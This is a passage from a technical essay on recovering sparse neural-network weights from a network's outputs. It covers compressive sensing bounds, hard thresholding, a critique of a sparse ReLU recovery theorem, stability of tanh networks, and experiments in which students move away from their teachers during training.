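Even when the ℓ1 penalty selects the right support, it makes the coefficients too small. With one measurement y = 1 of a true θ = 1, and λ = 0.2, the minimum of (1 − θ)² + λ|θ| is at θ = 0.9. The Relaxed Lasso reduces this shrinkage by using the penalty mainly to choose the support and then refitting the remaining coefficients. Citing earlier work, Barth and von Petersenn also note that a small λ lets irrelevant coefficients in, while a larger λ can remove true coefficients along with the irrelevant ones.

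Iterative hard thresholding keeps the count but solves the problem only step by step. It repeats

θ ← Hₛ(θ − ηFᵀ(Fθ − y))

The expression in brackets is a gradient step of size η. Hₛ keeps the s largest entries and sets the others to zero. In the example, a gradient step from zero with η = ½ gives (1.5, 1.5, 3). Keeping only the largest entry gives (0, 0, 3), which is the answer.

#### Restricted isometry

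To prove that such methods work, one needs to know that F does not hide the difference between two sparse lists. The usual condition is restricted isometry, which requires that

α‖v‖² ≤ ‖Fv‖² ≤ β‖v‖²

for every list v with few non-zero entries. Two lists with s non-zero coefficients each have a difference with at most 2s. If the condition holds for such differences with α above zero, two different sparse lists cannot produce the same data. Nearly equal data then also imply nearly equal coefficients, since the distance between the lists is at most the distance between the outputs divided by √α. In the linear case, premises 2 and 3 therefore come from a single inequality. Tanh networks do not generally satisfy the corresponding condition.

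The ratio β/α is the condition number. Jain, Tewari and Kar (2014), in *On Iterative Hard Thresholding Methods for High-dimensional M-Estimation*, note that earlier proofs for hard thresholding required the condition number to be below a constant, at best about 3. Real data often exceed that limit. For example, two variables with a correlation of 0.9 have a condition number of 19.

Jain and colleagues proved convergence for any finite ratio, provided that the algorithm keeps more coefficients than the truth has. If the truth has s, the algorithm must keep

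s̃ ≥ 32(β/α)²s

For linear regression they set s̃ = 2,592κ²s, where κ is the condition number of the variables' covariance matrix. Even with perfectly uncorrelated variables (κ = 1) and s = 5, s̃ is 12,960 coefficients. In a problem with 1,000 unknowns, the algorithm would never discard any, so the constant is of theoretical rather than practical use. Their argument is not circular, though, because with enough data β/α stays below 9κ however large s̃ is, so one can fix s̃ first and then collect the data it requires.

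### How many samples are enough

The best-known guarantees concern tables F whose entries are independent draws from a normal (Gaussian) distribution. Barth and von Petersenn quote a textbook estimate for this case. For large p and moderately large s, the ℓ1 method finds the correct support with very high probability when

n > 2s·ln(p/s)

For p = 1,000 and s = 5, this is 10·ln(200), or about 53 samples. For p = 10,000 and s = 10, it is 20·ln(1,000), or about 138. For a fixed s, the estimate grows only logarithmically with the number of unknowns. With s = 5, going from a thousand unknowns to a million raises it from 53 to 122.

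*The Convex Geometry of Linear Inverse Problems* (2010) derives such numbers from a geometric quantity called the Gaussian width. The ℓ1 method fails if some direction away from the true list leaves the data unchanged and does not raise the sum of absolute values. In the three-coefficient example, the only direction that leaves the data unchanged is (1, 1, −1), and moving either way along it from (0, 0, 3) raises the sum. The Gaussian width measures the size of the set of directions that do not raise the sum. Once n is somewhat above the width squared, a random F leaves the data unchanged along none of them. *Convex recovery of a structured signal from independent random linear measurements* (2014) describes the change from failure to success near this value as a phase transition.

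The textbook estimate assumes large problems. *Simple Bounds for Recovering Low-complexity Models* (2011) quotes a bound without that assumption, 2s·ln(p/s) + 5s/4, which is only slightly higher. Both apply to one fixed list of coefficients and a fresh random F. Guaranteeing that a single F works for every sparse list takes more data. Rudelson and Vershynin prove a bound of 11.7s(1.5 + ln(p/s)) for this case in *Sparse reconstruction by convex relaxation*. The table compares all three figures with the number of training samples in Barth and von Petersenn's experiments.

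| Unknowns p | Non-zero s | Textbook estimate | Without large-size assumption | Every sparse list at once | Training samples used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 53 | 59 | 398 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 92 | 105 | 714 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 138 | 151 | 984 | 100 |

The first and last experiments use fewer measurements than even the textbook estimate. Recovery may still be possible, because that estimate is for the ℓ1 method. Without noise, 2s Gaussian measurements ensure that no two lists with s non-zero coefficients give the same data. For s = 5 that is 10 measurements, but recovering the coefficients from so few would generally require the exhaustive search.

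### Exact gradient pruning

Barth and von Petersenn return to the ℓ0 problem and write each coefficient as θⱼ = wⱼzⱼ, where wⱼ is a value and zⱼ is a switch that is 1 with probability γⱼ and 0 otherwise. They minimise the average of the loss plus penalty over all switch settings, weighted by their probabilities. This average can't be lower than the value at the best setting, and it equals that value when each γⱼ is the 0 or 1 that the best setting assigns to zⱼ. The new problem therefore has the same minimum as the original, but γ can vary continuously, so gradient descent applies.

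The obstacle is that p switches have 2ᵖ positions. Earlier methods estimated the average from random samples, which made the gradients noisy. Barth and von Petersenn avoid sampling by using the fact that the average of a squared quantity is the square of its average plus its variance. For one measurement y, the error is y − ΣFⱼwⱼzⱼ:

1. Each switch has average γⱼ, so the average error is y − ΣFⱼwⱼγⱼ.
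2. Each switch has variance γⱼ(1 − γⱼ), so the term Fⱼwⱼzⱼ has variance Fⱼ²wⱼ²γⱼ(1 − γⱼ).
3. The switches are independent, so these variances add up.

The average squared error is therefore

(y − ΣFⱼwⱼγⱼ)² + ΣFⱼ²wⱼ²γⱼ(1 − γⱼ)

Summing over the measurements and adding the average penalty, λΣγⱼ, gives the whole objective.

With one coefficient and y = F = w = 1, the objective is

(1 − γ)² + γ(1 − γ) + λγ = 1 − γ + λγ

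This is a straight line in γ, so its minimum is at γ = 0 or γ = 1. If λ is below 1, the minimum is at γ = 1 and the coefficient keeps its full value, and if λ is above 1, the minimum is at γ = 0 and the coefficient disappears. The variance term makes the line straight. Without it, the objective would be (1 − γ)² + λγ, whose minimum for λ = 0.2 is at γ = 0.9, the same shrinkage as with the ℓ1 penalty.

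Exact gradients can still lead to a bad local minimum. If w can vary too, the objective becomes 1 + γ(w² − 2w + λ). With λ = 0.2 and w starting at 0.05, the term in parentheses is positive, so gradient descent lowers γ. If γ reaches 0 before w has grown beyond about 0.11, descent stops there, with the objective at 1 instead of the optimal 0.2. Barth and von Petersenn reduce this risk by running 495 combinations of penalties and learning rates in parallel, each from a random start.

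The derivation also relies on the error being quadratic in the switches. For a tanh network, the average has no comparable short formula.

#### Support recovery in the experiments

In the table's experiments, the true coefficients were all 1, and the noise ranged from overwhelming to almost absent. Barth and von Petersenn counted the coefficients that each method wrongly included or left out, and took the median of ten runs. With uncorrelated columns and little noise, exact gradient pruning brought this count to zero. The Lasso and the Relaxed Lasso did not reach zero even at the lowest noise level, and with 10,000 unknowns, neither did forward stepwise selection, which adds one coefficient at a time.

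Besides the training samples, every method in these experiments had 500 validation measurements, which it could use only to choose among its fitted candidates, not to fit them. The smallest case therefore used 550 measurements in total, about ten times the textbook estimate. The experiments show that ℓ0 methods can find the support where ℓ1 methods do not, but they do not establish that 50 measurements alone are enough for recovery.

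With 60 measurements, 200 unknowns and 3 non-zero coefficients, exact gradient pruning misclassified one coefficient in each of ten runs on the same data. The absolute errors of all the coefficients added up to only 0.07, so the misclassified one must have been tiny. The best sampling-based method misclassified 1.53 coefficients on average and took 7.46 seconds instead of 0.002. In a harder problem, with 200 measurements, 2,000 unknowns and 30 non-zero coefficients, exact gradient pruning made 8 mistakes and the sampling-based methods made more than 220. Here too, the number of measurements was below the textbook estimate of about 252.

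### Differential equations

The same methods can recover some nonlinear systems if the unknown coefficients enter the equations linearly. Suppose a quantity z follows the logistic growth equation, dz/dx = z − z². Given measurements of z and its slope, one can use ordinary sparse regression to fit the slope as a weighted sum of 1, z, z² and z³. The true coefficients are (0, 1, −1, 0).

Barth and von Petersenn point out that this requires either measuring the derivative directly or estimating it separately. The list of candidate terms must also contain the true ones. If the equation were dz/dx = tanh(az), with a unknown, the regression would no longer be linear, because the coefficient would be inside the nonlinear function. The weights in a network's hidden layer are also inside a nonlinear function.

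### Activation patterns

Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci, in *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, deal with this problem for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, one output and no biases:

y = Σⱼ vⱼ·ReLU(x·uⱼ)

The vector uⱼ holds the incoming weights of neuron j, and vⱼ is its outgoing weight. A neuron is either on or off for each training example, and the list of these states is its activation pattern. Once the pattern is known, the neuron is linear on the training data, because it outputs the weighted sum of its inputs where it is on and zero elsewhere.

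For three examples with inputs (x₁, x₂) equal to (1, 2), (2, −1) and (−1, 1), the neuron 3·ReLU(2x₁) outputs 6, 12 and 0. It is on for the first two examples, so its pattern is (1, 1, 0). Each output is 6x₁ times the matching entry of the pattern, which is a linear formula with one coefficient, 6, the product of the inner weight 2 and the outer weight 3. Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci use such fused weights, w = uv, throughout. Fusing removes the rescaling symmetry of ReLU neurons, since 3·ReLU(2x₁) and 6·ReLU(x₁) have the same fused weight.

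Since the patterns of the teacher's neurons are unknown, the method lists every possible pattern and gives each one its own copy of all the inputs, with zeros where the pattern is off. Placing these copies side by side produces a large table A, and the teacher's outputs can be written as y = Aw. Because w is zero except in the few places that belong to the teacher's neurons, finding the network is a compressive sensing problem.

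The table can be enormous. With 100 inputs and 50,000 examples, neurons that use at most two inputs have up to 495 million patterns, and A has 100 columns for each. The linear problem also doesn't require a neuron's weights to produce its own pattern, as a real ReLU neuron's weights do, so it allows "gated" units, such as one that passes on x₁ whenever x₂ is positive.

#### Recovering few neurons

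Earlier work had used activation patterns to recover networks with few *neurons*, whatever the number of weights in each. Wang, Hua and colleagues (2022), in *Overparameterized ReLU Neural Networks Learn the Simplest Model*, studied two-layer ReLU networks with weight decay, the usual penalty on squared weights. In their convex formulation, this penalty favours solutions with few active neurons. They considered a teacher that is a single linear unit, Gaussian data, and a student with a direct linear path from input to output. They showed that when n > 2d, where d is the number of inputs, the best student is exactly the teacher with high probability, however many neurons the student has.

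Plain linear regression needs only about half as many examples. With 100 inputs and 150 examples, it recovers the linear teacher exactly, but the ReLU student fails for every linear teacher whose outputs on the data are all non-negative. With fewer than 2d random points, some plane through the origin very probably has all the points on one side. A ReLU neuron that switches at that plane is linear on all the data, like the incorrect networks that fitted y = 2·ReLU(x) on positive inputs. Ruling out a richer set of candidate networks therefore requires more data.

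For several ReLU neurons, Wang and colleagues give a condition on the data that guarantees recovery, but it is not a simple threshold like 2d. The more recent *Local Linear Recovery Guarantee of Deep Neural Networks at Overparameterization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers deep networks, but it is about recovering the target function, not its parameters.

### A guarantee for sparse ReLU networks

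Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci describe their theorem as the first recovery result for sparse network weights. The inputs are independent Gaussian numbers, and the teacher has at most s non-zero fused weights. It must also satisfy one of two conditions:

- (a) every inner weight is −1, 0 or 1, every neuron has exactly k non-zero inner weights, and the outer weights are arbitrary;
- (b) the inner weights are arbitrary, every neuron has between a minimum number and k of them that are non-zero, and the outer weights are 1 or −1.

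These conditions establish that every neuron is on for at least a fraction ε of the examples and that any two neurons' activation patterns differ on at least a fraction ρ of them. On Gaussian data, the fraction on which two patterns differ depends only on the angle between the neurons' weight vectors. ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂), which are 45 degrees apart, differ on about a quarter of the examples, while ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(−x₁) differ on all of them.

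#### The lemma and the theorem

Lemma 1 is a form of restricted isometry. After scaling every column of A to length 1, take any S columns. With high probability, according to the lemma, the constants α and β for these columns satisfy

α ≥ 1 − c√(1 − ρ) − S/((1 − δ)n^¼)

β ≤ 1 + c(S − 1)√(1 − ρ) + S/((1 − δ)n^¼)

where δ is a small positive number and c = (1 + δ)/(1 − δ). The more the patterns differ, the closer ρ is to 1 and the better both bounds become.

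Theorem 1 then applies the result of Jain and colleagues. The algorithm is iterative hard thresholding on the table A:

1. Start from some w and compute the errors Aw − y.
2. Move w by −ηAᵀ(Aw − y), with η = 2/(3β).
3. Keep the s̃ largest entries, where s̃ ≥ 32(β/α)²s, and set the rest to zero.
4. Repeat.

After on the order of (β/α)·log(f(w⁰)/ϵ) steps, where f is half the sum of squared errors and w⁰ the starting point, the loss is within ϵ of the teacher's. The squared distance between the student's and the teacher's fused weights is then at most 2ϵ/α. With α = 0.5 and ϵ = 0.000001, the distance itself would be at most 0.002. For these networks, the theorem would therefore establish premises 2, 3 and 4 together, since it gives an algorithm that reaches the right weights and bounds their error in terms of the remaining loss.

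#### Whether the conditions can hold together

The constants α and β in the theorem must hold for S = 2s̃ + s columns, but s̃ itself depends on β/α. This circularity is harmless in linear regression because β/α stays bounded as s̃ grows, but in Lemma 1 the bound on β grows in proportion to S.

Suppose the teacher has a single non-zero weight and ρ = ½, and ignore the terms with δ and n, which only make the bounds worse. The smallest conceivable s̃ is 32, so S = 65. The lemma then gives α ≥ 0.293 and β ≤ 46.3, a ratio of about 158, which requires s̃ to be at least 798,000. Recomputing the bounds for that s̃ raises the requirement to about 475 trillion, and repeating the step raises it again.

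Only a very large ρ could stop this. The ratio of the two bounds always exceeds 2s̃√(1 − ρ). Inserting this into s̃ ≥ 32(β/α)²s gives

1 − ρ < 1/(128·s̃·s) ≤ 1/4,096

so any two patterns would have to differ on more than 99.97% of the examples. Three patterns cannot do that. On each example, at least two of the three must agree, so some pair differs on at most two thirds of the examples. Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci's own argument from condition (a) establishes a ρ of at most 0.22, and that is for neurons with one input each.

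The sample size is also a problem, because the lemma's bound on α is positive only if the number of examples, n, exceeds S⁴. Since S is at least 65, that means more than 17.8 million examples to recover one weight. They call the required number modest because the number needed for the two properties of the patterns grows with the number of non-zero weights, not the total number of weights.

Bounds can be pessimistic, so the true α and β might still have satisfied the theorem. However, when A contains every pattern, α is zero. The simplest case of condition (a) has two inputs and one non-zero inner weight per neuron. There are then four possible neurons, ReLU(x₁), ReLU(−x₁), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₂). Consider the four columns of A that contain x₁:

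- x₁ where x₁ is positive, and zero elsewhere;
- x₁ where x₁ is negative, and zero elsewhere;
- x₁ where x₂ is positive, and zero elsewhere;
- x₁ where x₂ is negative, and zero elsewhere.

The first two add up to x₁, and so do the last two. The sum of the first pair minus the sum of the second is therefore zero on any data, so these four columns do not satisfy restricted isometry for any positive α. Yet the patterns differ on at least about half of the examples, so for large n Lemma 1 would give an α of about 0.29 or more, which means the lemma is false as stated. Its proof computes the smallest eigenvalue as if every pair of columns overlapped equally. Here opposite patterns do not overlap and the other pairs overlap by half, so the smallest eigenvalue is zero.

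This affects what the algorithm finds. Suppose the teacher is ReLU(x₁), whose fused weights on the four columns are (1, 0, 0, 0). The table has only eight columns, so an algorithm that can keep 32 or more never discards any. It therefore reduces to plain gradient descent, which, starting from zero, converges to weights close to (0.75, −0.25, 0.25, 0.25). This solution reproduces the teacher's outputs exactly but with the wrong weights.

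In this example, the sparsest solution is still the teacher, so an algorithm that kept only one weight could find it. Other teachers have genuine rivals. The networks

ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂)

both compute x₁ + x₂, and both have four non-zero fused weights. A theorem of this kind would at least have to exclude teachers with such opposite pairs.

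Condition (b) has another difficulty. If a neuron has two or more real-valued weights, turning its weight vector slightly can change its state on just one example. A complete list then contains patterns that differ on only one example, so ρ is at most 1/n. In their appendix, Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci draw patterns at random instead and argue that the sampled patterns will include the teacher's and be well separated, but Theorem 1 requires the complete list.

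The proof as it stands therefore does not extend the compressive sensing guarantees to sparse networks. Some of the experiments suggest that sparse ReLU networks are still recoverable in many cases.

### What the experiments measured

The experiments differ from the theorem in several ways. Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci start from a small number of random patterns, not the complete list, and keep only s weights instead of s̃. After the first pass through the data, they also update the patterns to match the current weights. They compare this procedure with iterative magnitude pruning, which trains a dense network, removes the smallest 10% of its weights, resets the others to their initial values, and repeats these steps until the network is sparse enough.

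The planted tasks used random sparse teachers with 100 inputs and 50,000 examples generated from each teacher. The students had the same architecture and the same limit on non-zero weights. The main text reports their peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares the mean squared output error with the square of the largest target value. In one task with 10 outputs, 10 hidden neurons and 10 non-zero weights, hard thresholding reached 48.67 decibels in 3 seconds and pruning reached 24.81 in 28 seconds, which correspond to typical errors of about 0.4% and 5.7% of the largest output. Across the planted tasks, hard thresholding was more reliable than pruning for networks with one output and competitive with it for networks with ten.

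PSNR measures how closely the student's outputs match the teacher's. Neither score shows whether the student's non-zero weights were in the same places as the teacher's, and the main text does not report a distance between their weights. An additional experiment comes closer to showing recovery. With 10 neurons and 500 non-zero weights, the student reached 161.44 decibels, an error of less than one part in 100 million. In a typical ReLU network with one hidden layer, the only ways to change the weights without changing the function are to renumber or rescale the neurons, so such a close match on so many examples makes it likely that the weights matched too.

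The score in that experiment also depended heavily on how often the patterns were updated. It was 161.44 with updates at least every four steps, but 36.63 after 100 steps with updates every five. Without any updates, it was 19.88, an error of about 10%. The version with fixed patterns is closest to the theorem and did worst, although it had only ten random patterns. Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci also report when the set of active columns stopped changing, and take this as a sign of support recovery. This is weaker evidence than the near-perfect score, because the set can stop changing without matching the teacher's.

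The MNIST handwritten digits have no teacher, so they can only test approximation. On the task of telling 0 from 1, a network with one neuron connected to one pixel classified 98.85% of the test images correctly after hard thresholding, while pruning to the same size gave 50%, no better than chance. With 10 neurons and a limit of 100 non-zero weights, hard thresholding reached 99.2% and pruning 50.15%. On all ten digits, with 10 neurons and a limit of 1,000 weights, hard thresholding reached 88.73% and pruning 77.66%, though hard thresholding took about three times as long.

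The planted tasks do have teachers, but they do not test recovery from few data. A student with 100 inputs, 10 hidden neurons and one output has 1,000 fused weights, so 50,000 examples provide 50 equations for each unknown. With that much data, sparsity may make the right weights easier to find, but it is not needed to compensate for a shortage of examples.

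## Why nearly equal outputs need not mean nearly equal weights

A student that matches its teacher to one part in 100 million probably has nearly the same weights, but that inference relies on premise 3. The identifiability theorems cover only networks whose outputs are exactly equal. We can infer nearly equal weights from a small error only if the network is also stable, meaning that nearly equal functions have nearly equal parameters, up to symmetries.

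It is much easier to prove that nearly equal weights give nearly equal outputs. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) proves that if no weight exceeds a given size, the outputs on a bounded range of inputs change by at most a constant times the largest change in any weight. Identifiability rules out two really different settings of the weights with exactly the same outputs, but there could still be pairs whose outputs differ by 0.001, 0.00001 and so on while their weights stay far apart, so it doesn't guarantee that nearly equal outputs come from nearly equal weights.

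### Two neurons that nearly cancel

Take a tanh network with two hidden neurons and no biases:

f(x) = −(1/ε)·tanh(x) + (1/ε)·tanh((1 + ε)x)

For ε = 0.01, the input weights are 1 and 1.01 and the output weights are −100 and 100. For ε = 0.02, the input weights are 1 and 1.02 and the output weights are −50 and 50. The two networks' outputs reach about 0.45 and differ by less than 0.004 at every x. Their parameters are about 71 apart, because the two output weights each differ by 50. Renumbering the neurons or flipping their signs doesn't bring the two settings any closer.

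Both networks are irreducible, so premise 1 is true of them, and knowing the function exactly would determine ε. But f divides a small difference between two tanh values by ε, which approximates a derivative, so for every small ε the result is close to the same function, x/cosh²(x). Increasing ε from 0.001 to 0.002 changes the output by less than 0.0004 but moves the parameters by about 707, so the parameter distance cannot be bounded by a fixed constant times the output difference.

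Both networks have four non-zero parameters, so sparsity, measured by the ℓ0 count, cannot distinguish them. An ℓ1 penalty would select the network with ε = 0.02, because its ℓ1 norm is 102 rather than 202, regardless of which network was the teacher.

Ordinary training can produce such pairs. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, trained networks from standard random starts on several regression tasks, using softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. In a substantial share of runs, the input weights of two or more neurons approached each other while their output weights grew in opposite directions, apparently without limit. The loss kept falling, but extremely slowly. In the limit, such a pair computes

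c·σ(w·x) + (v·x)·σ′(w·x)

where σ′ is the slope of the activation function. The slope of tanh is 1/cosh², so the example above is the case c = 0.

The final losses in these runs were similar to those at ordinary minima, so a cancelling pair could not be detected from the loss alone. Martinelli and colleagues found more of these pairs when the target function was rougher, and found them in every hidden layer of deeper networks. The runs show that training can enter the region where stability fails, but not how often a student of a typical sparse teacher would do so, because the targets did not come from teachers with known weights.

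### Measuring how flat a direction is

The same weakness is measurable in any network. Let J be the matrix of rates at which the training outputs change with the parameters, with one row for each output and one column for each parameter. A small parameter change v then changes the outputs by about Jv. The singular values of J measure how much it stretches or shrinks parameter changes in different directions. If the smallest singular value is s, a small parameter change in some direction changes the outputs by only about s times its length, so an output error of size δ is compatible with a parameter error of about δ/s.

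For the cancelling pair at ε = 0.01, increasing the second input weight changes the output at a rate of up to about 45 per unit. Moving all the parameters together in the direction of larger ε changes it by at most 0.00003 per unit. The network is therefore more than a million times as sensitive in the first direction as in the second, and this gap widens as ε shrinks because the first sensitivity grows while the second falls. Martinelli and colleagues observed the same combination in their trained networks, where the loss became sharper in some directions and flatter in others as training went on.

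Barth and von Petersenn examined the singular values in their simulations. A convergence theorem for nonlinear compressive sensing, based on restricted isometry, requires all of them to be at least 1 after division by the square root of the learning rate. The typical and minimal values were several orders of magnitude smaller, so the theorem doesn't apply to their networks, although recovery might still be possible.

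### Stability results for ReLU networks

Berner, Elbrächter and Grohs (2019), in *How degenerate is the parametrization of neural networks with the ReLU activation*, studied stability under the name inverse stability. Given a weight setting Γ and another function g that is close to Γ's function, they ask whether g has some weight setting close to Γ. Allowing any setting for g takes care of the symmetries. They call a set of networks inverse stable if

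distance between the weights ≤ s·(difference between the functions)^α

for fixed positive numbers s and α. The property fails if one compares only outputs. Their example, for inputs between −1 and 1, is

g(x) = k·ReLU(kx₁) − k·ReLU(kx₁ − x₂/k²)

The two terms differ by at most 1/k, so with k = 100 the output never exceeds 0.01. A network with all weights at zero therefore approximates g closely. But g's slope jumps by 10,000 at a kink, and in a network with one hidden layer that jump is the product of an inner and an outer weight. Every two-neuron network that computes g exactly therefore has a weight of at least 100.

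Berner and colleagues exclude such cases by comparing slopes as well as outputs, but other failures remain. Suppose a neuron has incoming weights (5, 0) and an outgoing weight of zero, so it contributes nothing. The function 0.001·ReLU(x₂) is close to this zero output in both value and slope, but producing it with this neuron requires changing the incoming 5 to zero. An ℓ0 penalty would remove this problem, because it would already have set the unused 5 to zero. The remaining failures involve neurons whose weight vectors point in the same or exactly opposite directions.

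Under conditions that rule these cases out, they prove that two networks with one hidden layer and no biases have nearly equal weights if their slopes are nearly equal. Each neuron's largest incoming and outgoing weights must have equal size, no two neurons may have parallel incoming weights, and the last two incoming weights of every neuron must be positive. The distance between the two networks' weights is then at most four times the square root of the largest difference between their slopes. To guarantee that every weight matches to within 0.01, the slopes would have to agree to within about 0.000006 everywhere.

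An ordinary training loss does not measure slopes, so a low loss would not be enough to apply this theorem. Measuring slopes would not help with the tanh example either, since those of the networks with ε = 0.01 and ε = 0.02 differ by only about 0.005. The difference is this small because tanh has no kinks that would reveal a large weight.

### Stability results for tanh networks

*Full Rank and Stable Sampling of Tanh Networks* (Grohs and Trödler, November 2026) gives results for tanh networks of any depth. It fixes an architecture with P parameters and calls a setting of those parameters regular if it meets essentially the minimal conditions for identifiability that Vlačić and Bölcskei found. These conditions allow zero weights but no redundant neurons.

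Their main theorem is that every change of the parameters alters the function at a nonzero rate if and only if the setting is regular. That rate may be extremely small, as in the cancelling pair. They also prove that for almost every choice of 2P + 1 inputs, the exact outputs at those inputs determine a regular network up to renumbering and sign flips. For a network with 751 parameters, that is 1,503 inputs. Propositions 4 and 6 need infinite data, while this result needs only an explicit and fairly small number of inputs, as long as the outputs contain no error.

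To handle outputs with some error, Grohs and Trödler restrict the parameters to a closed and bounded set of regular settings. If the error at the 2P + 1 inputs is small, the error at any other input is then at most a constant times as large. Their proof also shows that the distance between the parameters of two nearby networks is at most 2√P/s times the largest difference between the networks' sampled outputs, where s is the smallest singular value of a suitable part of J.

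Premise 3 therefore holds for these networks with qualifications. Limiting the weights to 100 excludes cancelling pairs with ε below 0.01, so the constant stays finite, but it may still be far too large to be useful. A student with more neurons than its irreducible teacher has no such guarantee, because its exact solutions are all reducible and therefore not regular.

### A student with ten times as many parameters

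Barth and von Petersenn tested recovery in two sets of experiments. In one, they labelled 300 points using their 72-parameter tanh teacher, which has two inputs, hidden layers of 5 and 8 neurons, and one output. They added noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 to the labels and trained the 751-parameter student, which has two hidden layers of 25 neurons. The loss included the smooth approximation to the ℓ0 count, multiplied by a factor λ between 0 and 1. After training, they deleted parameters whose removal barely worsened the loss on separate validation data, then converted the student to the normal form.

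The median test loss over ten runs at each value of λ was lowest between about 0.3 and 0.5 and rose on either side. Mild compression thus helped the student predict new data, and plots of the teacher's and student's functions overlapped closely. But the weights did not match, because at these penalties the students still had more non-zero parameters than the teacher, and their arrangement looked different. Higher penalties produced sparser students but worse predictions. Barth and von Petersenn conclude that no value of λ led to exact recovery from the starting points they tried.

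That conclusion describes the outcome correctly, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause. Suppose the student had been restricted to the correct 72 parameters and training had found the best possible fit. By the usual estimate from linear regression, noise would still leave an average squared output error of about 72 × 0.0064/300, or 0.0015. The typical error would be about 0.04, ten times the largest difference between the two cancelling pairs above. Weights in flat directions could therefore be far from the teacher's even under these conditions.

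Choosing λ by test loss is also a questionable way to find the right support. Barth and von Petersenn cite a result by Meinshausen that, in linear regression, an ℓ1 penalty cannot both select variables consistently and predict at the best possible rate. Their penalty shrinks large weights less than ℓ1 does, but the λ that predicts best may still keep some unnecessary parameters. The normal form can also display equivalent students differently when they contain redundant neurons, so the different arrangements are weaker evidence than the excess parameters.

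### Students that start at or near the teacher

The other experiments remove the difficulty of finding the teacher from a random start. Teacher and student both had two hidden layers of 25 neurons and 751 parameters. There was no sparsity penalty, the training set contained 10,000 examples, and the learning rate was 0.001. Barth and von Petersenn measured the Euclidean distance between the two networks in normal form and repeated each experiment 20 times. They ran three versions:

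| Start | Noise in the labels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each parameter within 10⁻⁶ of the teacher's | None | Distance falls, then rises, while training and test loss keep falling |
| Exactly at the teacher | Variance 0.001 | Distance and test loss rise while training loss falls |
| Exactly at the teacher | Several levels, 100 passes through the data | Final distance grows with the noise, almost as a straight line on logarithmic axes |

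They report that the rise in the noise-free runs, which they call the ℓ2 rebound, occurred with different learning rates, data sets and initial perturbation sizes. They conclude that training finds "functionally equivalent but structurally distant parameter configurations" and that the loss is complicated even in the immediate neighbourhood of the teacher. They see this as a fundamental difference from linear compressive sensing.

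The teachers in these runs were all dense. If most of a teacher's parameters are known to be zero, the others may be easier to determine, because removing the zero parameters' columns from J can never lower its smallest singular value.

#### Why the rebound is surprising

Let h be the student's parameters minus the teacher's, and let e be the list of output errors on noise-free training data. Close to the teacher, e is approximately Jh. Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. For a loss of ½‖e‖² it changes h at the rate −Jᵀe, so the squared distance changes at the rate

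d/dt ½‖h‖² = −h·Jᵀe = −(Jh)·e ≈ −‖e‖²

To leading order, the distance between the student's and teacher's weights can't increase. It should fall quickly at first, as the student's errors in steep directions shrink, and then level off, because its errors in flat directions hardly change. The same holds for training on small batches, since the teacher fits every batch exactly. Steps that are too large could increase the distance, but they would normally increase the loss too.

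Grohs and Trödler prove an exact version. Within some radius of a regular teacher, each sufficiently small step τ multiplies the student's distance from the teacher by at most 1 − τs²/2. The radius must be small enough that J changes by no more than s²/(6M) within it, where M bounds the largest singular value. With M = 1 and s = 0.001, J could change by only about 0.0000002, and halving the distance at the guaranteed rate would take about 1.4 million steps. A random perturbation of up to 10⁻⁶ in each of 751 parameters puts the student about 0.000016 from the teacher, which may already be outside this radius.

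Work on inverse problems, which reconstruct causes from measured effects, gives a more general condition. The tangential cone condition requires the error of the linear approximation to be at most a fixed fraction of the true difference in outputs. *Regularization of Inverse Problems* (2020) shows that gradient iteration then never moves further from the solution. According to *Local Analysis of Inverse Problems* (2011), a form of stability together with a smoothly varying derivative implies this condition, so stability also helps training near the solution. If the condition fails, the iterates can diverge even on perfect data, so a rebound on clean data is possible but needs an explanation. *On the tangential cone condition for electrical impedance tomography* (2021) warns that an observer could mistake such divergence for an effect of noise.

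#### Possible explanations

Barth and von Petersenn suggest a connection with overparameterised networks, whose minima can form connected regions without barriers between them. But their student was the same size as the teacher, and the 10,000 examples far exceeded the 1,503 that suffice for exact data. Their teachers were also regular, because they satisfied the stricter 1993 conditions. By the theorems of Grohs and Trödler, the teacher is therefore almost certainly an isolated solution, with no exactly flat path along which the student could move away from it.

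The loss could still have a nearly flat valley that bends. After the student has corrected its errors in steep directions, the remaining output error is so small that the function's curvature may outweigh the linear term, and following the valley down could briefly move the student away from the teacher. But halving the perturbation halves the linear term and quarters the curvature term, so the effect should disappear for small enough perturbations. The rebound occurred at every perturbation size tested, which counts against this explanation unless all of them were too large.

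Rounding error, by contrast, matters more as the perturbation shrinks. If the training used 32-bit numbers, which are common in deep learning, neighbouring values just above 1 are about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart, so a perturbation of 10⁻⁶ spans only about eight of these gaps. An update smaller than half a gap is rounded away. With a learning rate of 0.001, a weight just above 1 would stop moving once its gradient fell below about 6 × 10⁻⁵, while much smaller weights could keep moving because their possible values are closer together.

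This could produce a rebound. Suppose an output depends on the sum of two parameters, whose errors are 1 and −0.5 in some small unit. Gradient descent would change both parameters equally, bringing the errors to 0.75 and −0.75 and reducing the distance from 1.12 to 1.06. If rounding freezes the first parameter, only the second changes, and its error moves to −1. The output error still falls to zero on both training and test data, but the distance rises to 1.41. Repeating the experiment with 64-bit numbers would be a simple test of this explanation.

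The third possibility is that two neurons with nearly equal biases change places when the neurons are sorted into normal form. If the biases are spread over an interval of length 1, the chance that any two in the same layer start close enough for the initial perturbation to swap them is roughly 0.2% per run. A swap would make the distance jump to about the size of the weights, many thousands of times its starting value. This could affect occasional runs, but it is unlikely to affect the median of the 20 runs.

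#### The missing scale

Barth and von Petersenn rescaled each run's curve to lie between 0 and 1 before plotting it. A distance that falls from 0.000016 to 0.000012 and returns to 0.000015 would therefore look like a large rebound, as would one that ends ten times as far away. The curves alone do not show whether the students finished far from their teachers.

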